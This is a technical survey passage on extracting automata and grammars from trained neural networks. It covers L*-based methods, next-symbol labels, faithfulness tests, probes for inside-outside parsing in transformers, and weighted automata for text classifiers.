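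The partition also has no transitions of its own, because the next vector depends on the whole prefix. Its main use is therefore finding counterexamples. The network's different answers after different prefixes justify the states of the resulting machine, so the machine describes behaviour and gives little information about where the network stores anything.

### The right automaton from the wrong network

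Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100, with three runs per language. The table gives accuracy over the last ten positions and the average number of positions before the first mistake (at most 101, counting the start symbol).

| Language | Accuracy at the end | Positions before first mistake | Target extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
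| Only 1s | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| One bracket type, depth 1 | 99.6% | 88 | 3 of 3 |
| One bracket type, depth 2 | 100% | 45 | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | 65.0% | 59 | 2 of 3 |
| Parity | 45.8% | 17 | 2 of 3 |

When the transformer had learned the language well, the method found the target machine, usually in a fraction of a second. On Parity, it also returned the correct two-state machine in two of the three runs, although the networks began to fail after about 17 positions. At the end of the long strings, the extracted machines agreed with the networks only 49.6% of the time on average, no better than guessing.

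This happens because the search starts from short strings and ends as soon as the machine and the partition agree. A two-state machine has only four transitions. If the network handles short strings correctly and its vectors fall into two regions, the search can check all four transitions within a few symbols and never reach a string long enough to expose the failure. In the third run, the search did find discrepancies and ran until the 30-second limit.

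The mismatch is milder for brackets of depth 2. All three runs returned the target automaton, but the networks made their first mistake after 45 positions on average. Their accuracy was perfect at the end, probably because many test strings would have entered the dead state by then, where the correct label never changes.

So extracting the target automaton doesn't show that a network has learned the language, even though networks that have learned it usually yield that automaton.

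### Missing dead states

Adriaensen and Maene repeated the experiment with only legal strings in training, so training never reached the dead state. For three languages, the method generally extracted the target machine without its dead state. The networks trained on strings of 1s seem to have learned to accept everything. They scored 0% at the end of ordinary test strings, and the extracted machine matched their outputs there 100% of the time. This is a much better demonstration of faithfulness than recovering the target, because the machine reproduced the networks' mistakes. Parity has no dead state, and its results barely changed.

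They also point out that a common measure can fail to detect a missing dead state. Many studies train a network to mark the legal next symbols, and count a string as accepted if the network permitted every symbol in it and then permitted the end. For example, a machine for the language of `()` repeated any number of times might be correct except that an illegal `)` at the start leaves it in the start state. After that `)`, it wrongly permits the string to end. The machine still gets a perfect score, because the string already counts as rejected at the first illegal symbol.

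Whether the machine has learned the wrong language depends on whether its language means the strings it accepts or the strings it can generate. Judged by its last label, it wrongly accepts `)`, but it never generates that `)`, and the set of strings it can generate is exactly right. The dead state matters for a model that has to classify or continue strings from other sources, but not for one that only generates its own.

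### Labels for every next symbol

Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, aim to learn a DFA for a model's truncated support, the set of strings it can produce under a given sampling rule. Ordinary L* works poorly here because nearly everything a good model generates is legal, so the algorithm gets few examples of what the model rules out.

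Their solution is to use more of the information in each legal string. For every prefix x, they record whether x is itself in the language, and for every symbol σ a continuation label

φ(x, σ) = 1 if some string in the language begins with xσ, and 0 otherwise.

In the smallest DFA for the language, φ(x, σ) is 0 exactly when σ leads to the dead state. The string `()` in Dyck-(2,2) has 15 labels:

| Prefix | May end | `(` | `[` | `)` | `]` |
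|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `(` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `()` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A language model supplies these labels directly. After each prefix, the researcher applies the sampling rule and sees which symbols remain. (The two definitions coincide provided that generation always ends eventually. Otherwise the rule might permit a symbol that no complete string contains at that point.)

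The zeros in the labels mark symbols that may not come next, which legal strings alone don't show. For example, every string of 1s belongs to both the language of all-1 strings and the language of all binary strings, so strings of 1s alone can't distinguish the two languages. A single label marking 0 as an illegal next symbol can. More generally, Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that if two minimal DFAs differ and the target language isn't empty, some string in the target language has different labels under the two.

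### From a wrong label to a counterexample

Their algorithm, L*<sub>nsp</sub> (for "next symbol prediction"), replaces the equivalence query with a sample of labelled strings from the model. It looks for a label that the current DFA gets wrong and turns it into an ordinary counterexample, which L* can process as usual. There are three cases:

- If the DFA is wrong about whether a prefix is in the language, the prefix is the counterexample.
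- If the DFA allows a next symbol that the model forbids, the algorithm searches the DFA for the shortest way to complete the string. The DFA accepts the result and the model rejects it.
- If the DFA forbids a next symbol that the model allows, the algorithm asks the model to complete the string. The model accepts the result and the DFA rejects it.

Suppose the model has learned Dyck-(2,2) perfectly and the sample contains only `()`. L* starts with the empty string as its only test word and soon builds a DFA with two states, one for the empty string and one for `(`. Every symbol leads from the first state to the second. From the second, `)` leads back to the first, and the other three symbols lead to the second again.

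This DFA allows `)` as the first symbol, but the model doesn't. The shortest way to complete the string in the DFA is to add another `)`, so the counterexample is `))`. L* learns from it that `(` and `)` need separate states, because adding `)` completes only `(`. The new state is the dead state, and with the test words collected so far, `[` looks the same as `)`. The DFA therefore sends an initial `[` to the dead state, although the model allows it. The algorithm then has the model continue from `[`. The model may produce `[]`, which would be the next counterexample because the DFA rejects it.

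One sampled string has thus produced two kinds of counterexample. In the experiments, L*<sub>nsp</sub> needed six such steps for Dyck-(2,2). The DFA allowed too much in one of them and too little in the other five.

### A guarantee about the model's own strings

If the truncated support is regular, L*<sub>nsp</sub> is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, to return a DFA that gets every label right on all but a fraction ε of the strings the model generates. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the longest generated string.

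The proof rests on counting. There are only so many DFAs with at most n states, so a wrong one is unlikely to fit a large sample by chance. The standard bound says that a sample of

m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

strings is enough, where H is the number of candidate DFAs. With eight states and four symbols, there are at most 2<sup>107</sup> of them. For ε = δ = 0.01, the bound asks for about 7,900 strings. In practice, about ten were enough for Dyck-(2,2).

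The guarantee applies to strings that the model produces, which is sensible if one wants to know what it will write. Earlier guarantees based on sampling needed a distribution that included illegal strings, and any choice of that distribution is artificial. The labels extend the guarantee one symbol beyond the model's usual output, since they cover every symbol the model could have added to a typical prefix. The model may still behave quite differently after a prefix that it almost never generates, and the DFA can be wrong there without violating the guarantee.

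### Why richer labels don't make extraction easy

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that, even with this many labels per string, an algorithm cannot in the worst case learn the automaton efficiently from random examples alone, without querying the model. They start from a 1994 theorem by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant that learning DFAs from labelled random strings is as hard as breaking standard cryptography such as RSA.

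The new proof encodes an ordinary classification problem in the next-symbol labels. It starts with any DFA A that accepts only strings of a fixed length N and constructs another DFA that accepts a string of length N + 1 if A accepts its first N symbols or its last symbol is 1. Any prefix shorter than N can be completed whichever symbol comes next, so its labels are always the same. After N symbols, a 1 is always allowed, but a 0 is allowed only if A accepts the prefix. The label for that 0 is the only informative one in the string, and predicting it means solving the original classification problem. The construction adds at most N + 1 states. The result applies to any learner, including neural networks, not only to algorithms that output a DFA.

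Membership queries alone don't suffice either. For example, a DFA with 41 states can recognise the strings that end in a secret sequence of 40 binary symbols, but there are about a trillion possible secrets. Every prefix can still be completed, so the continuation labels are always 1, and a query with k symbols rules out at most k secrets. Having the model generate a single string reveals the secret, because the string has to end in it. L*<sub>nsp</sub> therefore requires the model to complete strings as well as classify them.

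Generation doesn't help with rare exceptions. If a model accepts every binary string of length 40 except one, random generation will almost never produce that string. Each membership query can rule out only one candidate, so no practical amount of testing can rule out such an exception.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether an idealised recurrent network is exactly equivalent to a given DFA, even with unlimited time and full access to the weights. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks with exact rational numbers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Such a network can therefore run any program as it reads symbols, and accept a string if and only if the program has halted by the end of the string. The network is then equivalent to a DFA that rejects every string exactly when the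 program never halts, which no algorithm can decide for all programs.

Real networks have limited precision, so whether an extracted automaton describes one can be determined in principle, but not in practice. A transformer limited to 250 symbols, for example, can receive about 10<sup>150</sup> different strings made from four bracket symbols, which is too many to test.

### Eleven languages

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on six Tomita languages, Parity and four bounded Dyck languages, whose DFAs have between 2 and 86 states. They counted a next symbol as allowed if it was at least 5% as likely as the most likely symbol (min-p sampling with a threshold of 0.05). They repeated each extraction ten times.

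With well-trained models, 100 generated strings were enough to recover the target DFA almost every time. Even for Dyck-(4,3), the largest, the extracted DFAs had an average of 85.6 of the 86 states. Ordinary L*, given only accept and reject labels, failed on all three Dyck languages it was tested on, even with 1,000 strings, because about 99.5% of the strings in its sample were legal. Before measuring these results, Bhattamishra and colleagues retrained several models that had made errors, which helped the results.

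The imperfect models are more informative. On Parity, extraction with 100 strings always produced the correct two-state DFA, but with 1,000 strings from the same model, the average was 18 states. L* adds a state only when the model's outputs distinguish it from the existing states, so the smallest DFA for the model's language has at least as many states as the extracted one. The model therefore hadn't learned Parity, and extraction had produced the correct DFA only because the sample was too small, much as in Adriaensen and Maene's experiment.

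In one run, the extracted DFA had 26 states. Comparing it with the true DFA produced 1,000 strings on which the two disagreed within 16 seconds, and 987 of these were real errors by the model. For example, the model rejected `0010000000000`, even though it has a single 1. All 1,000 strings that the model itself had generated were legal, so reading its output would have revealed no errors. A less well-trained model of Dyck-(2,2) gave a DFA with 189 states and accepted `()[]()()()[]()[]]`, where the last bracket has no partner.

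Extraction is much slower when the model is poorly trained. The time needed to close the table is proportional to the product of the number of access words, the number of test words and the alphabet size. With 1,000 of each kind of word and four symbols, that is four million entries, many of which require running the transformer. Poorly trained models typically needed thousands of states, and in those cases the algorithm reached about 1,000 states and had not finished after a day, so extraction is hardest for the models that most need explaining. In his thesis, *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, Bhattamishra (2026) doubts that even a faithful automaton for a modern language model would be of much use, because it might have millions of states.

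### Better than the target at predicting the model

The best evidence that these automata describe the model comes from two general-purpose language models from Meta, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Bhattamishra and colleagues chose these models because they process text one byte at a time rather than in longer tokens. The prompt described a regular language and gave a few examples, and the model's output was restricted to the symbols of that language and a newline to end the string. They extracted a DFA from 100 strings and tested both it and the target DFA on 1,000 new ones, counting a string as correct only if every label was right.

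| Language | Model | States extracted | Extracted DFA correct | Target DFA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 2, `(10)*` | 1B | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Tomita 4 | 7B | 35 | 99.6% | 0% |
| Tomita 7 | 7B | 128 | 96.4% | 76.6% |
| Parity | 7B | 39 | 98.1% | 2.7% |
| Brackets of one type, depth 4 | 7B | 99 | 97.8% | 73.3% |

In every row, the extracted DFA predicts the model better than the target DFA for the correct grammar does, so it must have captured something about the model's mistakes. The zeros exaggerate the mismatch, because a single wrong label at the start, such as whether the empty string is allowed, makes the target DFA wrong on every string.

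The extracted DFAs were less reliable on longer strings. For the brackets in the last row, 85% of the predicted errors were real, and the share was higher among the shortest ones. Most of the 100 sampled strings had fewer than 20 symbols, so the DFA's predictions for longer ones were guesses. With two types of bracket, fewer than 30% of the strings from the 7B model were legal, and the algorithm found more than 1,000 states without reaching a DFA that fit the sample.

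### The sampling threshold is part of the language

The general-purpose models were sampled with top-p, a rule that keeps the most likely symbols until their combined probability reaches p. For `(10)*`, the DFA extracted from the same 1B model differed from the target on two strings with p = 0.9 and on more than 500 with p = 0.95.

A sampling rule can exclude legal symbols as well as let illegal ones through. If two symbols are legal but the model assigns them probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, sampling with p = 0.9 excludes the second. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe the 7B model as too conservative because it left out legal strings such as `00000` in Tomita 7. The threshold may partly explain this omission, since a model can encode that a string is legal and still assign it a low probability.

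If a small change to the sampling rule produces a very different DFA, the DFA depends more on where the cutoff falls than on any rule the network follows.

### Testing states without extracting anything

Vafa and colleagues avoid the computation that extraction requires by testing the network directly against the true DFA. Their street map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections, and each state combines the current intersection with the destination, so the DFA has about 21 million states, far more than L*<sub>nsp</sub> could learn.

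Their compression test picks a state and two different routes that lead to it. It samples 30 complete continuations from the model after the first route, then checks whether the model gives every symbol in them a probability above 0.01 after the second route. If any symbol fails, the pair of routes scores zero. Their distinction test picks two different states and compares the shortest continuations that separate them on the map with the shortest that separate them for the model.

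The two tests can give opposite results. The transformer trained on random walks scored at least 0.99 on distinction but only 0.50 on compression. It nearly always told different states apart, but half the time it treated a single state as two. Extra states in an extracted automaton, like the 26 for Parity, are the same kind of failure. A test that looked only one symbol ahead would have missed the transformer's failure, because its compression score on that test was 1.00.

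They also tested two transformers trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and the other on synthetic ones. Earlier tests had rated them about equally, but the championship-trained model scored 0.00 on compression and the other scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship-trained model completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the other. The compression score therefore predicted how well each model handled unexpected moves.

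However, a pair fails the test if even one symbol has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other, though the model behaves almost identically in both cases. A score near zero shows that the model's allowed continuations differ, but not by how much. The detour experiments are needed to show that the differences have consequences.

The test also needs the true DFA, and it doesn't show what the network follows instead. To find out, Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct the map implied by the model's routes, adding a false street only when a route required one. The reconstructed map contained streets that run in impossible directions. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random. But the map reconstructed from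 the model's routes may not describe the model either, because the algorithm had to assume that some fixed map exists, and it failed to fit some of the routes.

### What would settle faithfulness

Since exact equivalence is out of reach, researchers need a way to show that an extracted automaton is wrong. The most useful requirement is that it should predict the network's behavior better than the target grammar does. If the extracted automaton is identical to the target grammar's, its agreement with the network is just the network's accuracy, so the extraction reveals nothing new. If the two automata differ, the researcher can run the network on strings where they disagree, as in the Parity experiment, which confirmed 987 of 1,000 predictions.

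The test strings should also go beyond the ones used for extraction, and include strings longer than those in training and prefixes with forced detours. For a binary language, it is possible to test every string of up to 20 symbols, since there are only about two million. Such a test would probably have revealed that Adriaensen and Maene's Parity networks failed after about 17 positions. The extraction should be repeated with more samples and other thresholds. If the number of states keeps growing, as it did from 2 to 18 for Parity, the automaton isn't finished.

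All of this concerns behaviour. To show that the network also has the automaton's states inside it, a researcher could swap the internal representations of two prefixes that the automaton treats as equivalent and check that the later answers don't change. In a recurrent network, the representation to swap is a single hidden state. In a transformer, it is the vectors at every position of the prefix. For prefixes of the same length, this is the same as swapping the prefixes themselves, which repeats the compression test. Swapping only the last vector tests the narrower claim that the network gathers the state at that position, and a transformer can fail that test while following the automaton perfectly.

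## Which methods work for context-free grammars and natural language

In a bracket language, each symbol shows whether it opens or closes a pair, so a reader can build the tree from left to right without revising it. In most context-free grammars, the same few symbols can form one phrase in one string and belong to two different phrases in another, and a reader needs the rest of the string to tell which. To explain what a network has learned from such a grammar, researchers need a hypothesis more complicated than a stack. The usual one is the inside-outside algorithm, which James Baker published in 1979.

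### Inside-outside on a string with two trees

A probabilistic context-free grammar gives every rule a probability. In this small example, S is the start symbol:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| `S → X T` | 0.6 |
| `S → T X` | 0.4 |
| `X → aa` | 0.5 |
| `X → ab` | 0.5 |
| `T → a` | 0.8 |
| `T → b` | 0.2 |

The string `aab` has two trees. In the first, the first two symbols form an X and the last is a T, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06. In the second, the first symbol is a T and the last two form an X, with probability 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16. The grammar therefore generates `aab` with probability 0.22, and the second tree accounts for 73% of that.

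Listing the trees soon becomes impractical. A string of 20 symbols can have more than 1.7 billion of them, even if every rule has just two parts. But it has only 210 spans (stretches of neighbouring symbols), and inside-outside computes two numbers for each span and each grammar symbol A. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that A expands into exactly the symbols from position i to position j. For rules with two parts, it is

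α(A, i, j) = Σ<sub>B,C</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> P(A → B C) α(B, i, k) α(C, k+1, j),

where k runs over the points at which the span can be split. The algorithm starts with the shortest spans and reuses their values for longer ones, a technique called dynamic programming. The outside probability β(A, i, j) is the probability of generating everything around the span, with A in its place. It starts at 1 for S over the whole string and works downwards:

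β(A, i, j) = Σ<sub>B,C</sub> [ Σ<sub>k<i</sub> P(B → C A) α(C, k, i−1) β(B, k, j) + Σ<sub>k>j</sub> P(B → A C) α(C, j+1, k) β(B, i, k) ].

The first inner sum covers the cases where A is the right-hand part of a larger phrase, and the second those where it is the left-hand part. Multiplying inside by outside gives the total probability of all trees that contain the phrase. For `aab`:

| Phrase | Inside | Outside | Product | Share of 0.22 |
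|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over the first two symbols | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.06 | 27% |
| X over the last two symbols | 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.16 | 73% |

The same method predicts a missing symbol. Suppose a string starts with `aa` and its third and last symbol is hidden. That symbol is either a T that follows an X, with an outside probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or the second half of an X that begins with `a`, with an outside probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The total is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.40 for `a` and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.22 for `b`, so the method predicts `a` with a probability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.22) = 65%.

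Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, prove that when a context-free grammar has generated the text, no method can beat the inside-outside algorithm at filling in hidden words, the task BERT is trained on. But the theorem concerns only the predictions, so a low loss isn't evidence that a network runs inside-outside.

### GPT on grammars that are hard to parse

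Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on grammars designed to be ambiguous. The hard grammars have seven levels from the root to the string, three symbols at each level below the root, and rules that expand a symbol into two or three others. One has the rules `11 → 8 8` and `12 → 8 8 9`, so two 8s in a row may be a complete 11 or the start of a 12. Half the strings of the hardest grammar are longer than 247 symbols, and the grammar probably generates more than 10<sup>80</sup> different strings.

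Extracting a DFA is not a realistic option for these languages, although they are, strictly speaking, regular. Every tree has the same fixed depth, so strings have at most 729 symbols, and every finite language has a DFA. But Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, point out that the number of states in such a DFA grows exponentially with the depth of the grammar. L*<sub>nsp</sub> had difficulty extracting DFAs with more than about 1,000 states, even for far simpler languages.

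Allen-Zhu and Li trained a linear probe to predict, for every position in a string, the label of the phrase that contains it at each level of the parse tree. The label of the first symbol's phrase can depend on later symbols, so the probe takes a weighted sum of the hidden states at all positions. The weights depend only on the positions, which prevents the probe from selecting hidden states by their content.

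They compared several versions of GPT. The original represents each position with its own learned vector, and a more modern version uses the distance between positions. A third version has fixed attention. Its eight heads always average the last 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 symbols, whatever those symbols are. They also trained DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, to fill in hidden symbols. On the hardest grammar, the results were as follows, where the divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones:

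| Network | Divergence | Labels just above the string | Labels halfway up | Labels just below the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, absolute positions | 0.00455 | 100% | 94.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT, relative positions | 0.00043 | 100% | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| GPT, fixed uniform attention | 0.00112 | 100% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa | not comparable | 100% | 96.3% | 77.5% |
| Untrained GPT | not given | 71.3% | 44.6% | 68.6% |

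The trained networks do much better than the untrained one, so the probe alone doesn't explain their accuracy. The untrained network's 68.6% near the root is less surprising given that there are only three labels and each covers a long stretch of the string. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that GPT learns the tree and that BERT-like models don't learn its upper levels well. For the hardest grammar, the claim about BERT-like models is right only near the root. Halfway up, DeBERTa's labels are slightly easier to decode than GPT's, and on the easiest of the hard grammars DeBERTa's accuracy is at least 99.7% at every level.

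A stricter probe reads only the hidden states at the last symbol of a phrase and next to it. It still recovers the phrase's label from GPT, but it doesn't recover the higher-level labels from DeBERTa. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can usually guess a masked symbol from about 20 symbols around it, so it has little need for the whole tree. That would also explain why DeBERTa falls short of the inside-outside algorithm, even though the algorithm is optimal for guessing masked symbols. Distant symbols may improve DeBERTa's guesses too little for it to learn to use them.

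### The inference to dynamic programming

Because attention heads tend to favour particular distances, Allen-Zhu and Li then subtracted the average attention at each distance and examined what remained. The last symbol of a phrase attended unusually strongly to the last symbol of the phrase immediately before it.

A dynamic programming parser would need this connection. To combine two phrases into a larger one, as when X and T form an S in `aab`, it needs both their labels. The probes found each label at the end of its phrase, so the network has to carry information from the end of the first phrase to the end of the second. Allen-Zhu and Li accept that they can't identify the exact computation, because there are far too many ways to arrange it. They argue that every arrangement needs the stored labels and the links between boundaries, and that finding both is strong evidence that the network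 does something like dynamic programming.

The attention patterns are weaker evidence about the algorithm than they seem, because of the results for the network with fixed attention. Its attention is the same for every string, so it can't favour the ends of phrases. Yet it predicts the hardest grammar better than the GPT with absolute positions, and its upper-level labels are easier to decode. Either dynamic programming doesn't require attention that favours the ends of phrases, or a network can do this well without dynamic programming.

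Attention that depends on the symbols may still be useful, since the GPT with relative positions was closer to the true probabilities than the one with fixed attention. The comparison between fixed attention and absolute positions is also imperfect, because the network with fixed attention has 1,024 numbers per position instead of 768, and Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network only once.

Nandakumar and colleagues have since proved that attention based only on position, not content, can be enough. For a grammar of fixed depth d in which all the rules for a given symbol have the same length, they construct a transformer with d attention layers and 5d + 7 further layers that gives almost no probability to illegal next symbols. The construction needs one attention head in each layer for every possible tree shape. With six rounds of rules that each have two or three parts, there can be about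 10<sup>88</sup> shapes. Allen-Zhu and Li's trained eight-headed network must therefore use a method that needs far fewer heads, which the proof doesn't explain.

Allen-Zhu and Li's probes can't distinguish dynamic programming from other parsing methods, because they look only for the phrases in the correct tree, which any successful parser would find. A dynamic programming parser records every phrase that fits locally, including those that don't belong to the tree. For `aab`, its table contains an X over the first two symbols as well as one over the last two. A probe for the phrases outside the tree would be a better test of dynamic programming.

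The argument mainly lacks an intervention. Sharma and colleagues had to block attention to the subject of a sentence to show that their networks relied on it to choose the verb. A researcher could do the same here by blocking attention from the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase before it, then comparing the damage with that from blocking other positions at the same distance. They could also replace the hidden state at the end of a phrase with one from a phrase with a different label. Since the grammar is known, the inside-outside algorithm can calculate exactly how the next-symbol probabilities should change if the network uses the label.

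Damaged strings could also be informative. Allen-Zhu and Li randomly changed symbols at 15% of the positions in a legal prefix and checked whether the network's completion would have fit the original prefix. It did in only about 30% of cases when the network had been trained on clean strings, but in up to 82% when some training strings contained errors. Most damaged prefixes have no legal completion, so any regularity in how the network continues them must come from something other than the target grammar.

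### Span probabilities in masked models

Zhao and colleagues tested more directly for the probabilities that the inside-outside algorithm computes. They fitted a probabilistic grammar to the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with hand-annotated parse trees, and used it to generate text for training models similar to BERT. The text has English syntax but makes no sense, which matters because a probe on ordinary English may recover the tree partly from the meanings of the words.

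Researchers trained probes to predict how likely a span was to be a phrase from the hidden states at its two ends. On treebank sentences, the predictions of a probe with one hidden layer had these correlations with the true inside-outside probabilities. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about masked words, and lower is better.

| Layers in the model | Perplexity | Spans of 2 words | Spans of 5 words | Spans of 10 words |
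|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 106.7 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 105.8 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 110.6 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

These are better targets than the labels of the correct tree, because wrong but plausible phrases get probabilities too. For long spans, however, some of the success may come from the probe rather than the model. With a linear probe, the 12-layer model's correlation for ten-word spans was only 0.51. On the related task of predicting tree depth, the more powerful probe was slightly more accurate than the linear one but less selective.

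The three-layer model is the most revealing because it has too few layers to work through the spans one length at a time. Zhao and colleagues also designed a transformer that carries out inside-outside exactly, with one layer per span length in the upward pass and another in the downward pass. For this grammar and a 25-word sentence, it needs about 50 layers with 1,600 heads each, and 80,000 numbers per position. Ignoring rare grammar symbols and compressing the rest reduced the number of heads to 15 and lowered accuracy moderately, but the design still needed about as many layers. The three-layer model predicted words as well as the 12-layer model, and its span probabilities were almost as easy to decode. Both models therefore probably use a shortcut that approximates the results of inside-outside, and the probes don't show what it is.

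### How the computation develops during training

The order in which a network learns gives some evidence about the procedure. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) used random grammars simple enough that one can calculate how well a network should predict at each stage. The grammars have three levels of rules, with eight symbols at each level. Each symbol has two rules with two parts and 16 rules with three, which allows 1,872 tree shapes.

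The network had to predict only the last symbol of each string. Parley tested it on strings of 27 symbols in which every rule has three parts. This tree shape occurs in only about one in 8,000 training strings, so a network that had memorised common shapes would fail.

The loss fell in steps. At first, the network used only the last few symbols, and these are ambiguous. If a string ends in `abc`, the three symbols may form one phrase, or `bc` may be a phrase on its own after another phrase that ends in `a`. If v is the number of symbols and f is the share of possible combinations that are rules, the loss at this stage should be about

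ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2,

and once the network can tell the two cases apart, it should drop to ln(vf). With v = 8 and f = 1/4, this is a drop from 1.21 to 0.69, which corresponds to choosing between 3.4 equally likely symbols and then between two. The later steps come from using more levels of the grammar.

Parley trained linear probes on four saved versions of the network to see which phrase labels were decodable at each step:

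| Training step | What the predictions take into account | Newly decodable label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | The last few symbols | None of the three tested |
| 16,384 | Whether the last three symbols form a phrase | Symbols 22 to 24 |
| 262,144 | The two lowest levels of rules | Symbols 19 to 21 |
| 2,097,152 | All three levels | Symbols 1 to 9 |

Each label became decodable when the loss reached the level that requires knowing it. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the labels than a probe on a finished network gives, since there would be no reason to expect an unused label to become decodable at that point.

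In six-layer and 12-layer networks, probes could also decode the label of the largest phrase from about the middle layer onwards, and a probe for the final symbol kept improving through the second half of the network. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second as the outside pass. Having to work out the shape of the tree changes the computation. A three-layer network trained only on strings with a single tree shape needed one layer for each level of the grammar, but a three-layer network trained on varied shapes never reached the final step, even with a wider hidden state and about ten million training steps.

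The name "inside-outside" is harder to justify. With f = 1/4, a complete string almost never has more than one tree, so a procedure that found this tree without weighing probabilities would predict about as well. One would also expect almost any computation done in steps to improve gradually over the second half of the layers. Parley made no interventions. An obvious one would be to swap the middle-layer vectors at the ninth symbol between two strings whose first phrases have different labels, then check whether the last prediction follows the new label.

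### Extracting a grammar instead of a DFA

Automaton extraction can go beyond regular languages if the symbols themselves mark the nesting. In a visibly pushdown language, each symbol always opens a level of nesting, always closes one, or always does neither. Bracket languages with unlimited nesting are visibly pushdown, and so is much of the syntax of data formats such as JSON. An algorithm can also decide whether two visibly pushdown grammars generate exactly the same strings, which is impossible for context-free grammars in general.

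A learner for these languages works with trees. It turns each opening bracket into a node with two branches, one for the material inside the pair and one that begins with the matching closing bracket and continues with the rest of the string. A tree automaton then assigns states from the leaves upwards. A version of L* learns this automaton by inserting trees into contexts, which are trees with a gap, whereas the original L* joins prefixes to continuations. Benoît Barbot and colleagues applied this to recurrent networks in 2021, using the hidden states to search for counterexamples. In *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026), da Silva and Yovine replaced that search with random sampling of trees, so the method needs only the network's yes or no answers and also works on transformers.

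Da Silva and Yovine found a serious flaw in the original approach, which assumes that the network rejects unbalanced strings and so never tests it on them. They demonstrated the problem on a transformer that someone else had trained to recognise balanced strings of one bracket type. The original approach produced the correct grammar, with two states and two rules, after 136 queries. But 78 unbalanced strings had also come up during learning, and when da Silva and Yovine tested the transformer on these, it accepted 33 of them.

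They then let the learner use such answers. It made 12,001 queries about unbalanced strings, some of them repeats because different trees can produce the same string. Of these, the transformer accepted 9,535, roughly half with too many closing brackets and half with too many opening ones. This is the most extreme case so far of a correct grammar extracted from an incorrect network. The new automaton also describes the errors, but it has 53 states and 259 transitions, and da Silva and Yovine have no method yet for minimizing the grammar derived from it.

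The method also requires the researcher to say in advance which symbols open and close a level, which is obvious for brackets. But the symbols in Allen-Zhu and Li's strings don't mark where phrases begin or end, and neither do most English words, so the method doesn't apply to those strings or to English.

### Large vocabularies

Natural language adds a second difficulty, because L* has to test every access word with every symbol of the alphabet. This is infeasible when the alphabet is a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by labelling transitions with ranges of values. They adapt the state merging method of Merrill and Tsilivis, so they work from recorded runs of the network.

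The test languages were versions of the Tomita languages with decimal numbers in place of the two symbols. In the second language, for example, numbers from 0 to 10 alternate with negative numbers down to −10. The extracted automata matched the recurrent networks on every test string for all seven languages, and were no larger than the automata for the original Tomita languages.

The agreement is less impressive than the infinite alphabet makes it seem, because the researchers divided the numbers into classes before extraction. With the negative numbers in one class and the rest in another, the task is an ordinary Tomita language. The automaton is also guaranteed to accept everything the network accepted in the recorded runs, but it may accept more. To use the method on text, researchers would first have to sort the words into classes such as nouns and verbs, which is part of what they hope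 to learn from the network.

These classes might be recoverable from the network. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained GPT on a grammar whose three basic symbols each stood for a set of interchangeable words, 300 words in all. The input vectors of words from the same set ended up close together, so a clustering algorithm could probably recover the sets before extraction starts. English words belong to many overlapping classes, though, so it isn't clear how well this would work for English.

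Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted weighted automata from two LSTMs that process real text, one that sorts news titles into seven topics and one that detects toxic comments. They clustered the outputs each network gave after each word, made each cluster a state, and counted how often each word moved the network from one state to another.

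The news titles contain about 20,000 different words, and half of them occur no more than about twice. With 40 states, each word has a table of 1,600 transitions, so most of these tables are almost empty. Wei and colleagues filled the gaps by borrowing from states with similar outputs, or by assuming that the word changes nothing. They also gave the automaton some chance of staying in its current state at every word, so that it would forget the context less quickly, and they created additional sentences by substituting similar words and deleting others. The figures show how often the automaton chose the same label as the network:

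| Method | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps left empty | 26% | 57% |
| Gaps filled with equal probabilities | 60% | 86% |
| Gaps filled from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| With slower forgetting as well | 82% | 92% |
| With additional sentences as well | 84% | 94% |

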